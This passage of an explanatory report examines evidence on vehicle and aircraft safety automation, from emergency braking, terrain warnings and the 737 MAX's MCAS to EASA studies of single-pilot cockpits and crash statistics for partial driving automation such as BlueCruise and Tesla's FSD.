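The evidence on pedestrians is less consistent. In 2022 IIHS estimated that emergency braking reduced pedestrian crashes by about 27 percent, three times the PARTS figure, but found no benefit on unlit roads at night. This is a serious gap because most American pedestrian deaths happen after dark. In IIHS track tests published in January 2025, two of the three cars tested usually hit a dummy wearing reflective strips like those on roadworkers' clothing.

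For heavy trucks, the best-known comparison is another IIHS study, published in 2020, which used crash rates per mile from American trucking companies. Trucks with emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 41 percent less often than trucks without it, and trucks with only a warning did so 44 percent less often. Unlike in cars, the braking added no visible benefit beyond the warning. Professional drivers may respond better to warnings, or the companies that bought each system may have differed in other ways. IIHS also found that when automatic braking failed to prevent a crash, it typically cut the truck's speed by more than half before impact.

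### False alarms and switched-off systems

Honeywell collected the alerts that its terrain warning systems recorded on more than 18 million flights up to mid-2012. IATA published the results without checking them independently. Of the alerts that relied on the terrain map, 44 percent occurred because the destination runway was missing from the database, often because the airline had not installed the latest update. Another 12 percent occurred when pilots manoeuvred close to terrain they could see. Only about 2 percent occurred because an aircraft was descending too early or flying towards terrain or an obstacle.

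Darby (2012) reports in *À la Mode* that when pilots responded to an alert, they most often took about two seconds, whether it was a mild caution or an order to pull up. Pilots also ignored some alerts, as might be expected when so few signalled genuine danger. The recordings don't include the weather or the time of day, so nobody can tell how many of the ignored alerts were safe to ignore.

In at least one crash into terrain, the captain may have learned to expect warnings on the approach after hearing them there in clear weather. According to IATA, other pilots told investigators that they could not fly that approach without setting off warnings, even when they were in no danger. Pilots who work in mountains sometimes switch the system off because of such warnings.

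Satellite-navigation interference has made the problem worse. In conflict zones, armed forces broadcast false signals to mislead drones, and airliners pick them up too. A terrain warning system that receives a false position checks the aircraft's altitude against the wrong part of the map. Hunt's *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* cites an estimate that interference affects about 900 flights a day, and quotes a pilot who says crews sometimes have to disable the terrain alerts. The FAA warns that once pilots lose trust in such systems, it is hard to regain.

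In 2024, a working group on false satellite signals called the damage to terrain warnings its greatest safety concern. Its findings are on the website of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. The warning system may keep malfunctioning after the true signal returns. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, adds that false signals can also cause errors in TCAS, the system that warns pilots of possible collisions with other aircraft. Satellite positioning made terrain warnings far better than the older altimeter-based version, but it also made them vulnerable to false signals.

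Carmakers rarely publish how often their systems brake unnecessarily, and the public figures are poor substitutes. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of unexpected braking, or roughly one complaint for every 6,200 cars. Most drivers who experience unnecessary braking never report it to the regulator, so the true rate must be higher, but how much higher can't be determined from the complaints.

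Much of the public evidence on trucks is anecdotal. Jonathan Wood, who drives a 2026 Kenworth for a large fleet, told Overdrive's *Trucker to Congress* (2026) that its automatic braking system had braked hard when there was no threat, and that he had to intervene. His account supports OOIDA's complaint about false activation but doesn't show how common the problem is. To compare the harm from false activations with the rear-end collisions that automatic braking prevents, a regulator would need to know how many false activations occur per million miles and how many of them lead to a crash.

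However well a safety system performs on a test track, it cannot prevent crashes if drivers switch it off. IIHS researchers who inspected cars at dealers' service centres reported in 2018 that front crash prevention was on in 93 percent of them, but lane-departure warnings and similar lane systems were on in only 51 percent. Emergency braking rarely bothers drivers, whereas a lane warning may sound whenever they change lanes without signalling.

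### How MCAS turned a safeguard into a hazard

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. When the aircraft was at a steep angle to the oncoming air, close to a stall, the engines made the nose rise more easily than certification rules allowed. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS worked like a protective system, staying inactive until the aircraft seemed to be near a dangerous angle and then acting without a command from the pilots, although Boeing has said it was not an anti-stall system.

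On each flight, MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle sensors. In October 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots used the switches on their control columns to raise it, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019, a false sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed, killing 157 people.

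Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The company assumed that a crew would treat the system's effects as a known type of fault, in which the tail moves by itself, and quickly cut power to the tail's motor. The crew that flew the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed had done this, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit, and had landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail by hand. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

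MCAS could do more damage by mistake than Auto-GCAS. Auto-GCAS makes a brief climb and returns control to the pilot, and a needless climb is usually harmless. A false command to push an airliner's nose down soon after take-off can kill everyone on board, so MCAS needed much better evidence before acting and a firm limit on what it could do, but it had neither.

Protection against a stall can work well. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) reports no fatal loss-of-control accident in the past decade among aircraft of the latest generation, whose flight computers keep them within safe limits. That decade excludes the crash of Air France 447, in which this protection stopped working. Airbus also has a commercial interest in how the generations compare, because by its own count Airbus aircraft made 79 percent of the latest generation's flights in 2025, and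 it assigns the 737 MAX to the older generation.

Boeing changed MCAS before the 737 MAX returned to service. The software now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays inactive if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. Comparing sensors does not catch every error. The computers on the Qantas A330 that pitched down twice in 2008 compared the angle from three units, but they still acted on brief false readings from one unit because their designers had not allowed for errors in that pattern.

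## Can an airliner fly as safely with one pilot at the controls?

Nobody has yet shown that it can. The most detailed attempt was a study for EASA, with final reports dated June 2025. The researchers could not demonstrate that flying with one pilot in cruise would be as safe as flying with two in today's cockpit. A second pilot is harder to replace with a computer than a specific check, such as the one a terrain warning performs, because a pilot can check everything, including things that no engineer thought to list.

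### What the two proposals would change

In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), one pilot would fly alone in cruise for up to two and a half hours, including the time the resting pilot needs to wake up and hear what has happened. The solo period could begin only with the autopilot on, no serious faults and no bad weather expected. If something went wrong, the pilot flying would wake the other pilot and end the solo period early.

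Single-pilot operations (SiPO) would leave one pilot on board for the whole flight. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) examines several ways to do this. Airlines could fly today's airliners with one pilot, as some operators do with small aircraft, but regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft. Flight attendants could train as back-up pilots, but they would have to stay in practice, and every flight would need one. A person on the ground could help several aircraft at once, if the radio link were reliable and secure. Giving each flight its own ground pilot for the whole flight would not reduce the number of pilots needed. The remaining option is automation that does the second pilot's work.

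The best safety argument for eMCO is that it could make pilots more alert for landing. Cruise takes up more than half of flight time but accounts for only about a tenth of fatal accidents, so a little more risk in cruise might be worth a better-rested crew on approach. It also extends an existing airline practice. European rules let one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, with another 20 minutes afterwards to wake up properly.

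The economic argument is that airlines would need fewer relief pilots on long flights. Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, expected no saving from this because they assumed that limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same. That assumption seems inconsistent with the definition in their annex, which describes eMCO as a way to extend flight time with the minimum crew. If the limits stay, airlines will pay for new equipment and still need relief pilots on the longest routes. Relaxing the limits would save airlines money, but the European Cockpit Association's objection about longer shifts would then apply.

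Either version would need new automation. In a 2022 presentation, Airbus said its aims for an eMCO cockpit included managing a drowsy or incapacitated pilot, reducing workload, helping with system failures and allowing a safe lavatory break. Manufacturers did not give the researchers details of how their systems would do this.

### How the European study worked

The Dutch and German aerospace centres, NLR and DLR, carried out most of the research. The consultation group included Airbus, Dassault, Embraer, the FAA and the pilots' federations, according to Ferraiuolo (2025), in *Final report on stakeholder engagement*. The researchers reviewed earlier studies, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. Zon and Roelen then examined about two dozen situations, from a routine radio call to a fuel leak, and asked what would change if one pilot were resting.

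Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, tested what happens when a pilot has to work soon after waking. Sleep inertia is the grogginess that follows sleep, and earlier research suggests that it can last up to 35 minutes. Five crews arrived at a DLR Airbus A320 simulator at three in the morning, after less than four hours' sleep on average. They began a simulated flight at six. Half an hour later, the first officer settled down to sleep in the cockpit, wearing electrodes that recorded brain activity, and the captain flew alone.

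Two crews completed the planned rest of two and a half hours. The other three had to end theirs after 67 minutes because their destination airport closed, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. The crews that completed the rest faced the same closure and fire about 40 minutes after it ended, when any grogginess should have passed.

| Average time from the start of the fire | Full rest (2 crews) | Rest cut short (3 crews) |
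|---|---|---|
| Engine set to idle | 0.9 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| Fire button pushed | 0.9 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
| First extinguisher released | 1.0 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Second extinguisher released | 1.8 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| Fire warning cleared | 2.3 minutes | 6.1 minutes |

The urgent actions took about the same time in both groups. Clearing the warning took longer after a short rest, mainly because one crew needed 11 minutes, but that step is not urgent. More troubling, one of the three first officers woken early did not consider himself fit to act. His captain had to do both pilots' work and check it himself, which he managed with more effort than usual.

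Fischer and colleagues had hoped to test ten crews twice each, but recruitment was difficult, and they could not run statistical tests with only five crews tested once each. The conditions were also fairly favorable for the sleeping pilots. Both of the woken pilots with usable sleep recordings woke from light sleep, and people tend to be groggier when they wake from deep sleep. All of the first officers were also already in the cockpit rather than in a bunk elsewhere on the plane.

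### Tired, bored and unwilling to wake a colleague

Four of the five captains reported high levels of fatigue while flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Both captains who flew the full solo period also reported high boredom. They could not have their usual coffee or snacks, and they moved about less and called the cabin less often to avoid disturbing the sleeping first officer.

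The experiment can't show how much of this fatigue came from being alone, because no crew flew the same early-morning flight with both pilots awake. Marsman, Karwal and Simons (2024) reviewed earlier research for the same project in *Report on pilot fatigue and human performance*. According to Zon and Roelen, they found a lack of evidence on how spending a long time alone in a cockpit affects pilots.

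One risk is that the only pilot at the controls falls asleep, as happened on a Batik Air A320 in Indonesia in January 2024. The captain was already resting, with the first officer's agreement, when the first officer fell asleep too. For 28 minutes neither pilot answered the radio, and the aircraft left its planned route before the captain woke up. It landed safely. A single flight can't show how often this happens, but it does show that letting one pilot sleep relies on the other staying awake.

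The captains in the A320 experiment also hesitated to end the rest period, even when they realised that the airport's closure required it. In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) reported a similar tendency in a second experiment, which tested nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. In each crew one pilot, nearly always the less experienced, flew alone while the other waited elsewhere in the building.

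On one simulated flight, a passenger felt dizzy, lost consciousness, seemed to recover and then became critically ill. Meanwhile, the weather at Lisbon, the obvious place to land, got worse until the airport closed. The pilot flying had to decide when the problem was serious enough to call the other pilot back. Three pilots called when a diversion seemed possible, while six waited until they needed to divert. Those who called earlier reported a lower workload.

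Most of the pilots coped well with the work itself. On a scale from 0 to 10, their median ratings were 3 for mental demand and 9 for their own performance. On the other, harder flight, one hydraulic system overheated, and a second began losing fluid when the resting pilot returned, which left the aircraft dependent on its electrical backup. Workload became high for some pilots but varied widely between crews. The pilots considered a working autopilot essential for dealing with the failures alone.

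### Whether the returning pilot can help

The returning pilots in the A350 experiment had not slept, so Niedermeier and Buch imitated sleep inertia by telling them not to touch the controls or take part in decisions for 15 minutes. During the medical emergency, five of the nine broke this rule. Two resumed their duties within about a minute and a half of sitting down.

They were wide awake, so their impatience is understandable. A groggy captain might do the same, though, because people judge their own sleep inertia poorly and a captain remains responsible for the flight. A fixed waiting period therefore offers less protection than it appears to. Zon and Roelen want guidelines on what a pilot can safely do just after waking, which is more realistic than expecting a captain to watch an emergency in silence. But nobody yet knows enough about how sleep inertia varies between people to write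 those guidelines with confidence.

The same flight showed how a second pilot can help catch mistakes. One pilot who was flying alone chose to divert to Lisbon, having missed the notice that it had closed. The crew corrected the mistake after the other pilot returned and they went through the options together. A pilot checking his own choice would probably have missed the mistake again, because he would have relied on the same out-of-date picture of the weather. But a second pilot can also introduce a mistake. In another crew, the returning captain overlooked the notice and was the first to choose Lisbon.

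The A320 crews also said they found it hard to work as a team again after an interrupted rest. The researchers had given them no set procedure for briefing the returning pilot, so better procedures might help, as might a screen summarizing what had changed during the rest. Nobody has tested either with a pilot who has just woken in a bunk during a real emergency.

A pilot flying alone must stay strapped in because of the risk of sudden turbulence, and so can't go to the toilet. According to Zon and Roelen, healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between visits on average, which is less than the planned solo period. A pilot who can't wait must hand over to the resting pilot, who may still be half asleep.

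Shorter solo periods would help, but the resting pilot would spend a larger share of each one falling asleep and waking up. In the A320 experiment, pilots took about 14 minutes to fall asleep, and the plan set aside 20 minutes for them to wake up. Shortening the period by 40 percent, from 150 minutes to 90, would therefore reduce the maximum time for sleep by about half, from 116 minutes to 56.

A sudden loss of cabin pressure would be more dangerous. At 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. The sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask in that time. If neither pilot got a mask on in time, nobody would be in control. An automatic emergency descent would reduce this danger, and Zon and Roelen assumed that an aircraft suitable for eMCO would have one.

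### Noticing that a pilot is no longer fit to fly

Two pilots sitting side by side monitor each other without much effort. In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds (range: 30 seconds to four minutes) to notice that a colleague was pretending to be subtly incapacitated. With only one pilot, manufacturers would have to match that with sensors, cabin crew or both.

If a flight attendant checked on the pilot every 15 minutes, a collapse at a random moment would go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average. A flight attendant might also miss confused behaviour that another pilot would recognise, and cargo flights have no cabin crew. Cameras can track a pilot's eyelids, but sunglasses and changing light may interfere. Software can check for strange commands, but a pilot in cruise may give no commands for a long time. A button that the pilot must press regularly, as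 in some trains, would reveal a collapse sooner, but it would interrupt the pilot throughout the flight.

In February 2024, a Lufthansa A321 on its way to Seville flew for about ten minutes with no pilot able to control it, because the first officer had lost consciousness while the captain was in the toilet. The autopilot kept the aircraft steady until the first officer recovered enough to open the cockpit door. A delay of several minutes in cruise need not be dangerous if the autopilot is working, but the same delay on approach would probably cause a crash. Sudden incapacitation is therefore a much greater obstacle to single-pilot operations (SiPO), which have one pilot for the whole flight, than to extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), which leave one pilot alone at the controls only in cruise.

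Most impairment is less severe than unconsciousness. Pilots surveyed for EASA's *Report on pilot incapacitation management* noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, according to Roelen and van Droogenbroeck. The survey did not define the term, and many of these cases probably involved tiredness. The pilots who chose to answer may also have seen more of it than those who did not. Even if the true rate is much lower, a monitor that recognises only an unconscious pilot would miss most of the impairment a colleague notices.

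### How reliable would the automation have to be?

Under the 1% rule, which doctors use to assess pilots, an airline pilot may keep flying with a medical condition if the risk of sudden incapacitation is no more than 1 percent a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so the limit is equivalent to an hourly risk of 0.01/8,760, or about one in a million.

The rule then assumes that a collapse threatens the aircraft only during take-off, landing and the minutes around them, which make up about a tenth of a flight. It also assumes that the second pilot fails to take over safely once in 100 collapses during those minutes. Multiplying the three figures gives the risk of losing the aircraft:

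1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = one in a billion per flight hour.

Engineers use the same figure for system failures that would destroy an airliner. The calculation assumes that the second pilot always copes if the other collapses during cruise.

If nobody else on board can fly, a pilot's collapse in cruise is also fatal unless automation can land the aircraft, so the whole flight counts rather than a tenth of it. If automation fails to save the aircraft in a fraction q of collapses, the risk is q/1,000,000 per hour. To keep this at or below one in a billion, q must be no more than one in 1,000.

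| | Two pilots | One pilot and automation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given pilot collapses, per hour | One in a million | One in a million |
| Part of the flight in which this threatens the aircraft | One tenth | All of it |
| Highest acceptable failure rate of the backup | One in 100 | One in 1,000 |
| Risk of losing the aircraft, per hour | One in a billion | One in a billion |

If the automation were only as good as the second pilot near the ground, failing once in 100 collapses there, it would use up the whole allowance and could never fail after a collapse in cruise. If it failed once in 200 collapses near the ground, it could fail about once in 1,800 collapses during the rest of the flight.

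In eMCO, the backup has to notice the collapse, keep the aircraft steady and wake the other pilot, who then has to get to the controls and land. If the same target applies to each solo hour, this whole sequence can fail once in 1,000 collapses. The target is easier to meet than in SiPO because the automation doesn't have to land the aircraft, and the other pilot usually has some time to wake up.

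The rule's starting figure is about right. FAA researchers counted 39 incapacitations among US airline pilots from 1993 to 1998, or about 0.45 per million flight hours. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck give this rate as 0.45 per ten million, which appears to be a slip. The assumption that an incapacitated pilot stops doing anything is weaker. A confused pilot who keeps giving commands may be more dangerous than an unconscious one, and the automation would need a way to determine when to stop following those commands.

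It would also have to avoid doing so by mistake. If a monitor wrongly classified a healthy pilot as incapacitated once in 100,000 hours, it would produce ten false alarms for every collapse. Waking a sleeping colleague unnecessarily is a minor problem in eMCO, but in SiPO a false alarm might lead the automation to take control from the only pilot on board.

American accident records show how much a second pilot can matter. An FAA circular cited by Roelen and van Droogenbroeck lists 32 cases of incapacitation in charter and similar flights between 1980 and 1989, which led to 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases in the same period, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because investigators are more likely to hear about a lone pilot who collapsed and crashed than about one who recovered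 and landed. The charter and similar flights also used small aircraft that lacked modern emergency automation.

### What two pilots do on ordinary flights

Medical emergencies are rare, but crews often deal with smaller problems. A 2013 report by a working group of the FAA and the aviation industry found that crews manage a malfunction on about one flight in five.

Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA used this figure in 2019 to compare pilots' successes with their failures. Airline jets made about 244 million flights from 2007 to 2016 and had 388 accidents. If crews managed malfunctions on a fifth of the flights, they did so about 49 million times. Human error is usually blamed for 80 percent of accidents, which would be about 310 of the 388. By this estimate, crews managed about 157,000 malfunctions for every accident to which human error contributed.

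A failed cabin light and a failed engine can both count as malfunctions, so the ratio doesn't mean that pilots prevented 157,000 accidents for each one they caused. It also doesn't show how many of these problems needed two people. To judge eMCO, researchers would have to know how often one pilot in cruise catches something the other missed, and what would have happened otherwise.

Observers have also recorded disturbances from outside the aircraft, such as storms and last-minute instructions from controllers. In 2006, Ashleigh Merritt and James Klinect summarised observations from thousands of airline flights. Crews dealt with about four threats per flight, most of them from outside the airline, and made at least one error on about 80 percent of flights. They failed to notice roughly half of their errors, most of which had no consequences. Cross-checking between pilots is therefore far from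 perfect. An automated check would not have to catch every error to match it, but it would have to catch those likely to have serious consequences.

Unlike either of the European experiments, a NASA experiment with the FAA compared a lone pilot with two pilots who had been awake at the controls throughout. Randall Bailey and colleagues describe it in *An Assessment of Reduced Crew and Single Pilot Operations in Commercial Transport Aircraft Operations* (2017). Pilots flew a Boeing 737-800 simulator in two-pilot, reduced-crew and single-pilot conditions, first normally and then with system failures, including the loss of reliable airspeed readings.

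Pilots flying alone had a significantly higher workload than two-pilot crews, and they rated safety and their own performance significantly worse. However, pilots in all three arrangements overcame every failure.

The successes show that a lone pilot can often handle serious trouble even in an existing cockpit, but not that one pilot is as safe as two. If pilots handle 100 failures without losing the aircraft, the true rate of loss could still be as high as about 3 percent, and a test of that size could easily miss a smaller difference between one pilot and two. The higher workload is a warning sign because it leaves a pilot less capacity for a second problem, but it doesn't indicate how many more accidents would follow. Bailey and colleagues also used current equipment, so their results are more useful for identifying what a new cockpit must fix than for judging whether one could succeed.

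### When a pilot is the danger

People who argue for a second pilot usually assume that both pilots want to land safely. On 24 March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings A320 left the cockpit. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked him out and set the autopilot to descend. The plane crashed in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

A second pilot is another possible attacker, but could also stop an attack by the first. Suppose that every pilot has the same tiny probability p of trying to crash the aircraft, and that a colleague stops a share s of attempts. The risk of a deliberate crash is p with one pilot and 2p(1 − s) with two, so two pilots are safer if they would stop each other more than half the time.

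There are too few cases to measure s, but it must be close to zero when one pilot is locked outside. In eMCO, each pilot would regularly be alone for hours. If an attacker waited for that moment, the risk would approach 2p, which is higher than with either one pilot or two who stay together. The increase over current practice may be smaller than this suggests, because a toilet break gave Lubitz enough time alone. After the crash, many airlines required a second person in the cockpit during such breaks, though EASA later let them decide.

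Having more people in the cockpit has also stopped attacks. A lone pilot would have to fight off an attacker while flying the aircraft. In 1994, an off-duty flight engineer attacked the three crew members of a FedEx cargo aircraft with hammers. They were badly injured but overpowered him and landed. In October 2023, an off-duty pilot sitting in the cockpit of an Alaska Airlines flight tried to shut down both engines, and the two pilots stopped him.

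Software could keep a working airliner from hitting a mountain, much as ground-collision avoidance does for fighters. But it would stop a pilot like Lubitz only if the pilot couldn't switch it off. Pilots' unions demand an override, and the Qantas and 737 MAX accidents show why. A system that the crew couldn't overrule would protect passengers from a murderous pilot, but it would also remove the crew's defence against faulty software.

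### What regulators and manufacturers are doing

European and American rules still require two pilots on airliners. ICAO's standards set no worldwide minimum number of pilots. They rely on the airline's operations manual and the minimum crew set when an authority certifies the aircraft. Even if one authority approved extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), an airline would still need the agreement of the countries on its routes.

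The study's results have made it unrealistic for eMCO to start in Europe in 2027, the earliest likely date given in press reports in 2022. EASA has directed its rulemaking towards new cockpit technology for normal two-pilot flights, and it wants proof that this technology makes those flights safer before it considers any reduction in crew. The agency describes a future "Smart Cockpit" that would reduce workload, monitor the crew's performance and alertness, detect incapacitation and prevent security threats.

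This plan addresses the European Cockpit Association's question about why equipment that would make one pilot safer isn't already helping two. A system intended to replace part of a crew would first be used to improve safety. If it works, passengers will benefit even if eMCO is never introduced.

Two-pilot flights can provide good evidence about common problems. If pilots show signs of impairment even once in 1,000 hours, a million hours of flying would test a monitor on about 1,000 cases, and the other pilot could confirm whether it was right. Sudden collapses are too rare to test this way. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 collapses, EASA would need about 3,000 collapses without a failure. At 0.45 collapses per million hours, that would take nearly seven billion flight hours, or more than 60 years of flying by all the world's airlines. Researchers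 would have to use pilots who pretend to collapse, as the 1971 study did, and test the landing automation separately.

eMCO may still be possible despite EASA's caution. The experiments used existing cockpits and few crews. Zon and Roelen allowed for some new equipment, such as automatic collision avoidance, but could not assess systems whose details manufacturers had withheld. An aircraft with reliable monitoring, automatic checking of important decisions and a safe way for the pilot to take a toilet break might give a different result. To find out, Airbus and the other manufacturers will have to let independent researchers test one.

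SiPO is much further away. A lone pilot could collapse at any moment, so Roelen and van Droogenbroeck conclude that the aircraft "must be capable of autonomous flight", including take-off and landing. The pilot would then spend most of the time monitoring automation that could fly without help, and would be needed mainly for sudden, unforeseen decisions. Bainbridge warned about this kind of job, and a lone pilot would have no colleague to share it.

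## Is a car safer when it drives and the driver supervises?

Researchers who have compared cars with and without partial driving automation have found no convincing reduction in crashes beyond what emergency braking achieves in the same cars. They haven't shown that the automation increases crashes either. Tesla's published figures look far better, but they compare different kinds of driving. In several fatal crashes, investigators found that the person supposed to be supervising had stopped watching the road.

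### What the car does and what it leaves to the driver

Partial driving automation combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring, in which a camera finds the lane markings and the car steers continuously to stay between them. Lane-departure prevention uses similar sensors but steers only when the car is about to drift out of its lane. The driver must supervise partial automation the whole time it is on.

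*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes one such system, BlueCruise, in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E. On motorways that Ford has approved for it, the driver may take both hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph. But above 65 mph, the cruise control does not slow down for a stationary vehicle unless the sensors have already detected it moving. Ford chose this limit to avoid false alarms, because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car.

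Emergency braking is still available as a backup, unless the driver has switched it off. But Ford told the investigators that it did not expect current systems to recognise a stopped car confidently enough to brake at high speed in the dark. A driver travelling at 75 mph at night may therefore get no help. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and firm braking, the car needs about 120 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 3.6 seconds at 75 mph. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph limit.

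Carmakers sell these systems mainly as a convenience, because they relieve the driver of constant small corrections on long journeys. Some also claim a safety benefit. Ford says that a driver who pays attention is safer with BlueCruise than without it, according to Hindustan Times' *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*. That is plausible, since adaptive cruise control tends to keep a longer gap to the car ahead than people do. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, cites a study in which Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with General Motors' Super Cruise than when driving manually in similar conditions.

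Even a perfect system could prevent only a limited share of crashes, because drivers use most of these systems on motorways, where crashes are relatively rare. In 2021, only 6 percent of police-reported crashes in the United States were rear-end crashes or unintended lane departures on interstate highways. *Advanced driver assistance*, Mueller's overview for IIHS, the insurers' research institute, puts the upper limit at 17 percent fewer deaths and 9 percent fewer injuries if automation that never crashed drove every interstate mile. Emergency braking already prevents some of those crashes.

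### Separating partial automation from emergency braking

Cars with partial automation generally also have emergency braking, which by itself roughly halves rear-end crashes. Comparing them with cars that have neither would make the effect of emergency braking look like an effect of partial automation. Cicchino, a researcher at IIHS, could separate the two effects for the Nissan Rogue because buyers could order this SUV with different combinations of equipment. She matched Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019, and BMWs from 2013 to 2017, with police reports from 17 states. She estimated their mileage from odometer readings and adjusted for the state, the model year, and the driver's age and gender.

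On motorways, Rogues with emergency braking alone ran into the vehicle ahead 49 percent less often than Rogues with neither emergency braking nor partial automation, and Rogues with both did so 62 percent less often. The useful comparison is between the two equipped groups, and the cars with both systems had 26 percent fewer of these crashes than the cars with emergency braking alone. For lane departures, Cicchino likewise compared cars that had partial automation with cars that had only lane-departure systems.

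| Change in crash rate with partial automation | Motorways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, running into the vehicle ahead | −26% (−45 to 0) | −43% (−59 to −20) |
| Nissan, leaving the lane | −25% (−44 to 0) | −31% (−49 to −7) |
| BMW, leaving the lane | −11% (−32 to +17) | No significant difference |

The brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals. The differences in the Nissan figures are larger on slow roads, where drivers rarely use partial automation, than on motorways, so something else about the cars or their owners probably explains at least part of the apparent benefit. The cars may have better headlights, since the difference in lane departures was greatest in the dark, or more careful owners.

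If the slow-road difference captured everything except the effect of partial automation, dividing the motorway figure by the slow-road figure would isolate that effect (0.74/0.57 ≈ 1.3). By that estimate, the Rogues with partial automation had 30 percent more rear-end crashes on motorways than expected. But the range runs from about 17 percent fewer crashes to twice as many, which is far too wide to conclude that the system did harm. Nissan's cruise control also works at low speeds, so slow roads are an imperfect comparison. In addition, Cicchino knew only the cars' total mileage, not how much of it was on motorways. If buyers of partial automation did a larger share of their driving on motorways, its benefit there would look smaller than it was and the difference on slow roads would look larger, which is the pattern she found.

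The BMWs show how easily the effect of emergency braking can be mistaken for that of another feature. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), IIHS's sister organisation, had studied insurance claims for damage that these cars did to other people's property. Claims were 13 percent lower for BMWs with emergency braking and 25 percent lower for those that also had adaptive cruise control. The difference seemed to come from the cruise control, but Cicchino noticed that the same cars also had better emergency braking, so the claims cannot show which of the two features helped. The better system combined a camera with the radar, and on some models it worked at all speeds instead of only up to 35 mph.

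Adding lane centring to the BMWs brought no further reduction. HLDI found that emergency braking cut these claims by 8 percent on the Rogue, and that neither adaptive cruise control nor lane centring reduced them further. A comparison of General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise, limited to the relevant crashes on motorways, also showed no meaningful difference.

All of these comparisons could miss a moderate benefit, because they show which cars had the system but not whether it was on. Drivers who used Super Cruise had it on for an average of 40 percent of the miles where it was available. If a system prevented a quarter of the relevant crashes while it was on, and drivers used it for 40 percent of their motorway miles, equipped cars would have only 10 percent fewer of these crashes. The Rogues with partial automation in Cicchino's study had 69 lane-departure crashes on motorways,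 too few to detect such a difference reliably.

The Nissan and BMW systems were also early designs that required hands on the wheel, so the results may not apply to newer ones. In Mueller's overview, as it stood in December 2026, IIHS's verdict is "we don't know if it improves safety". Anyone who sells partial automation as a safety feature still has to show that it is one.

### What carmakers' figures leave out

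Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, works on city streets as well as motorways, but it is still Level 2. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes a chart in which Tesla reports about 5.1 million miles per major collision with FSD on, compared with about 0.7 million for a US benchmark. Taken at face value, these figures would make supervised cars about seven times as safe as the benchmark.

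Road type alone can produce a large gap in crash rates. In 2021, interstates accounted for 26 percent of the miles Americans drove but only 10 percent of the crashes, so their crash rate per mile was 0.10/0.26, or 38 percent, of the average. A system that had no effect, but that drivers used only on interstates, would have 2.6 times as many miles per crash as the national average and 3.2 times as many as driving on all other roads.

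This problem affected Tesla's older figures for Autopilot, its simpler system, which drivers used mostly on motorways. According to Cicchino, the researcher Noah Goodall adjusted those figures for the amount of motorway driving and concluded that crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported. Tesla now also publishes figures for non-motorway roads, which partly addresses the objection.

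The American benchmark also includes older cars and impaired drivers, a weakness it shares with the all-traffic baseline for driverless cars. A fairer baseline would be the same people manually driving the same Teslas on the same roads, with the cars' protective systems on.

Safety comparisons also depend on which crashes are counted. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the national rate at about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, or one every 480,000 miles. If a carmaker counted only crashes that set off an airbag, but its benchmark included every crash in police records, its cars would look safer even if people drove them exactly as they drove other cars.

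Drivers also decide when to use the system, and may take over when the road becomes difficult. If they then crash, the carmaker's rules determine whether the crash counts against the automation. If they avoid a crash, the mile counts in the system's favour. The figures therefore measure how the driver and the automation perform together, and are weak evidence of how the software would perform alone.

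Ford says drivers have travelled more than half a billion miles using BlueCruise. It has reported 32 crashes since 2021, three of them fatal, in which its driving automation may have been on. Three fatal crashes in 500 million miles would be 0.6 per 100 million, about half the national rate. But with so few fatal crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.8, and motorways are safer than average anyway. The count may also be incomplete. The NTSB found that Ford learned of one fatal crash two weeks afterwards, from a post the driver had written on an online forum.

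Crash counts without mileage can mislead in the opposite direction. Tesla accounts for most of the Level 2 crashes that companies report to NHTSA, but it also has a very large number of cars with Level 2 systems on the road.

### How drivers change after a few weeks

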